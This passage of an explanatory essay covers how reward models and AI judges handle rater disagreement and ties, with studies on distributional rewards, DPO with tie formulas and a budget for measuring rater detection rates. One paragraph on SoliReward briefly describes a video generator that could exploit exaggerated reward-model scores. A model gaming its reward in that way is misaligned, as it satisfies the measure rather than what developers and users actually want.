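Distributional reward models at least preserve the information needed to make that decision, because they predict both an average reward and how much people vary around it. One version treats a gap of less than 0.5 points as a tie and a gap of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. Fitted to the votes above, it would give A an average lead of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.37 for the poems, and 0.98 with a standard deviation of 3.9 for the necklace answers. The large spread for the necklace answers shows that they are divisive. A developer who used only the averages would train the model more strongly toward the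 long answer than toward the couplets, although the raters who noticed a difference would suggest the opposite.

### How reward models treat real disagreement

That version comes from *Diverging Preferences*, the study that sorted disagreements by cause. It used MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one felt strongly.

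Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements the researchers examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error, but they didn't test what the raters had noticed. The best evidence of divided taste is the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. People rarely feel strongly about a difference they can't see, although one side may have been reacting to an error that the other missed.

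Standard reward models did not recognize these pairs. The researchers used the size of the predicted lead to predict which pairs were divisive. They measured success with AUROC, the chance of ranking a random divisive pair above a random pair that raters agreed on. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every individual label scored 0.44. In principle, training on evenly split labels should pull the two responses' scores together, but the model has to predict the split for new pairs, which it evidently didn't learn to do.

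The distributional model raised AUROC to 0.62 and predicted raters' choices just as well (66.4% correct, compared with 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the full spread of raters' 1–5 scores reached 0.65 but was about two points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model. These models are better than chance at finding divisive pairs, but they would still miss many. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a model in which each answer's reward is a distribution.

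AI judges used in evaluation have the same problem. One judge named a winner in 74% of the divisive MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where raters agreed (73%). The researchers also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by AI judges. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request and others refused, and the judge always favored complying. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. A developer could also report results on them separately to track changes in how often a chatbot refuses.

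Ties need careful interpretation in evaluation too. On leaderboards where users compare two anonymous chatbots, 30–40% of votes are draws, and the usual rating systems move the two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions, but their likelihood depended little on how close the chatbots' ratings were. If two chatbots correctly add 2 and 2, a tie is the right label for that pair of answers but is little evidence of which chatbot is better.

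### What the raters are there to do

Whether poor discrimination should disqualify a rater depends on the rater's role. Besides evidence and authority, Coyne describes a third role, in which raters act as an extension of the designers and make the choices the designers would make if they had time. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, stating that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences.

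Raters who act as an extension of the designers need to notice what the designers would notice and apply the designers' taste rather than their own. The designers can overrule them. Coyne thinks this approach suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

Raters' ability to tell answers apart matters most when they supply evidence about facts. If two answers give different doses of a medicine, a rater who can't tell which is right adds only noise. But raters can also show what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. In that case, how many people notice the phrase is part of what the labels should measure, so a panel of unusually perceptive raters would make the community look more sensitive than it is.

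Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election. Coyne doesn't discuss discrimination tests, but the argument implies that an indifferent rater's vote should still count, just as an election counts the votes of people who barely care. But a rater who hasn't noticed how the answers differ hasn't really decided the question, so the developer should point out the difference and let them vote again rather than remove the rater.

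Coyne warns against combining conflicting roles. A developer can't select raters for agreeing with its own staff and then say they represent the public.

### Filtering or weighting

There is a good statistical case for dropping raters who rarely notice differences. A low detection rate, q, shrinks the effect of taste on a rater's choices but leaves about as much random variation, so the number of labels needed for a given precision rises with 1/q². Sixteen labels from a rater with a q of 0.2 provide as much information about taste as one label from a rater with a q of 0.8. If half the labels come from each kind of rater, dropping the labels from the low-q raters loses only about 6% of the information.

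This holds only if both kinds of rater have the same taste. Suppose half the raters read poetry often. Their q is 0.8, and 40% of those who hear the rhyme prefer couplets. The other half are casual readers with a q of 0.2, and 80% of those who hear the rhyme prefer couplets. If everyone heard the rhyme and these shares held, 60% would prefer couplets. The raw labels give 49%. Dropping the casual readers gives 42%, and weighting each label by the rater's q gives 45%.

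A better method is to estimate θ separately for each group and then average the estimates, weighted by each group's share of users, which gives 60%. The developer would need many more labels from the casual readers, but wouldn't mistake the tastes of perceptive people for everyone's.

Casual readers may also be the typical users. If most users never notice rhyme, training a chatbot on the preferences of people who do may reduce something ordinary readers value, such as clarity. Filtering raters can change results considerably. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts. Errors are different because a wrong dose can harm users who don't notice it. It is sensible to select raters by their ability to tell responses apart for questions of fact, and to keep everyone for questions of taste.

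*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that weighting training examples works for reward models in various settings with real human preference data. This is some evidence for weighting in general, but not for weights from discrimination tests in particular.

### A budget for 10,000 pairs

Suppose 50 raters label 10,000 pairs once each, or 200 pairs per rater. A minimal set of additional judgments could look like this:

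| Addition | Judgments | What it measures | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater repeats a pair, with positions swapped half the time | 500 (5%) | Retest agreement R | 4 points if R is 70% |
| A second rater judges a pair | 1,000 (10%) | Inter-rater agreement A | 3 points if A is 58% |
| Placebo pairs: two answers from one model | 200 (2%) | How often raters tick "no preference" when there is little to prefer | 6 points if the share is 20% |
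| Known-difference pairs: one answer has a planted error, and raters say which is more accurate | 500 (5%) | Detection rate for errors | 8 points if q is 0.5 |

These 2,200 judgments add 22% to the work. At $0.50 each, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, they would add $1,100 to a $5,000 budget, plus the cost of writing and checking the planted errors. In practice, the margins will be somewhat wider than those calculated for independent judgments, because each rater answers many times.

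If detection varies from trial to trial, an R of 70% and an A of 58% would give a q of about 0.63 (margin about 6 points) and a θ of about 0.82 (margin about 7 points). If the developer can make only one addition, the known-difference pairs are probably the best choice, because they measure detection directly.

The budget is enough to estimate averages for the whole dataset, or rougher figures for a few large categories, but not to rank the raters. Each rater would judge only ten known-difference pairs, and a rater with a true success rate of 75% would get between five and nine right about 92% of the time.

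It also can't show whether a particular pair is like the poems or like the necklace answers, because most pairs get only one label. To find out, the developer could choose 100 important pairs and show each to ten more raters, which takes another 1,000 judgments. If everyone who missed the difference ticked "tie", the poems would get at least four ties nearly every time and the necklace answers only about 1% of the time. Since many people won't tick it, the developer should also ask raters what difference they noticed.

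### Evidence from trained models

The best evidence that these methods improve a finished model comes from research on ties, which developers often discard. Meta, for instance, left out pairs with similar responses when it used DPO to train Llama 3. Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. When they included the ties using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula instead, the models performed as well as those trained with DPO without ties and stayed closer to their starting point.

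The tie formulas also stopped models from strongly favoring one of two nearly equal translations. On new tied pairs, the leads had a standard deviation of about 13 points for ordinary DPO trained without ties, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. But an automatic quality score determined which translations were tied, and a model's own scores determined which summaries were, so the experiments don't show what happens when people can't tell two texts apart.

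A model trained with Liu, Ge and Zhu's correction for missing ties won 54–56% of decided comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO. Language models judged the comparisons, and the researchers name the lack of human-labeled ties as their main limitation.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 182,000 human comparisons of videos, with ties allowed. Where raters chose a winner, using a tie formula barely changed how often the reward model picked the same video (73.4%, up from 72.6%). When they also counted ties, the formula raised accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality but hardly changed it for how well a video matched the request. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formula in a more recent video reward model.

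*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used its reward models to train a video generator. Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the resulting generator improved more. Its scores rose from 0.869 to 0.900 for realistic people and from 0.17 to 0.33 for motion quality. The ties seem to have stopped the reward model from giving a few good videos exaggerated scores that the generator could exploit.

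Both videos in each of those ties had passed a check for visible faults, so a viewer could still easily tell them apart. Lian and colleagues did not treat two failed videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. Both quality scores were also computed automatically. The result is good evidence for teaching a reward model that some answers are equally acceptable, but not for using discrimination tests to decide which answers those are.

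*Diverging Preferences* shows that distributional rewards detect disagreement better, but it doesn't train a chatbot with them. Better reward models may not be enough, because Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could closely match how people balance competing principles, but that language models trained with them might not.

No published study appears to have trained a model on labels corrected with discrimination tests. A developer could test this correction by training two reward models on the same 10,000 pairs, one in the usual way and one using the detection rates from the extra judgments. The developer would then train a copy of the same chatbot with each reward model and ask new raters which answers they prefer and whether they can find the errors.
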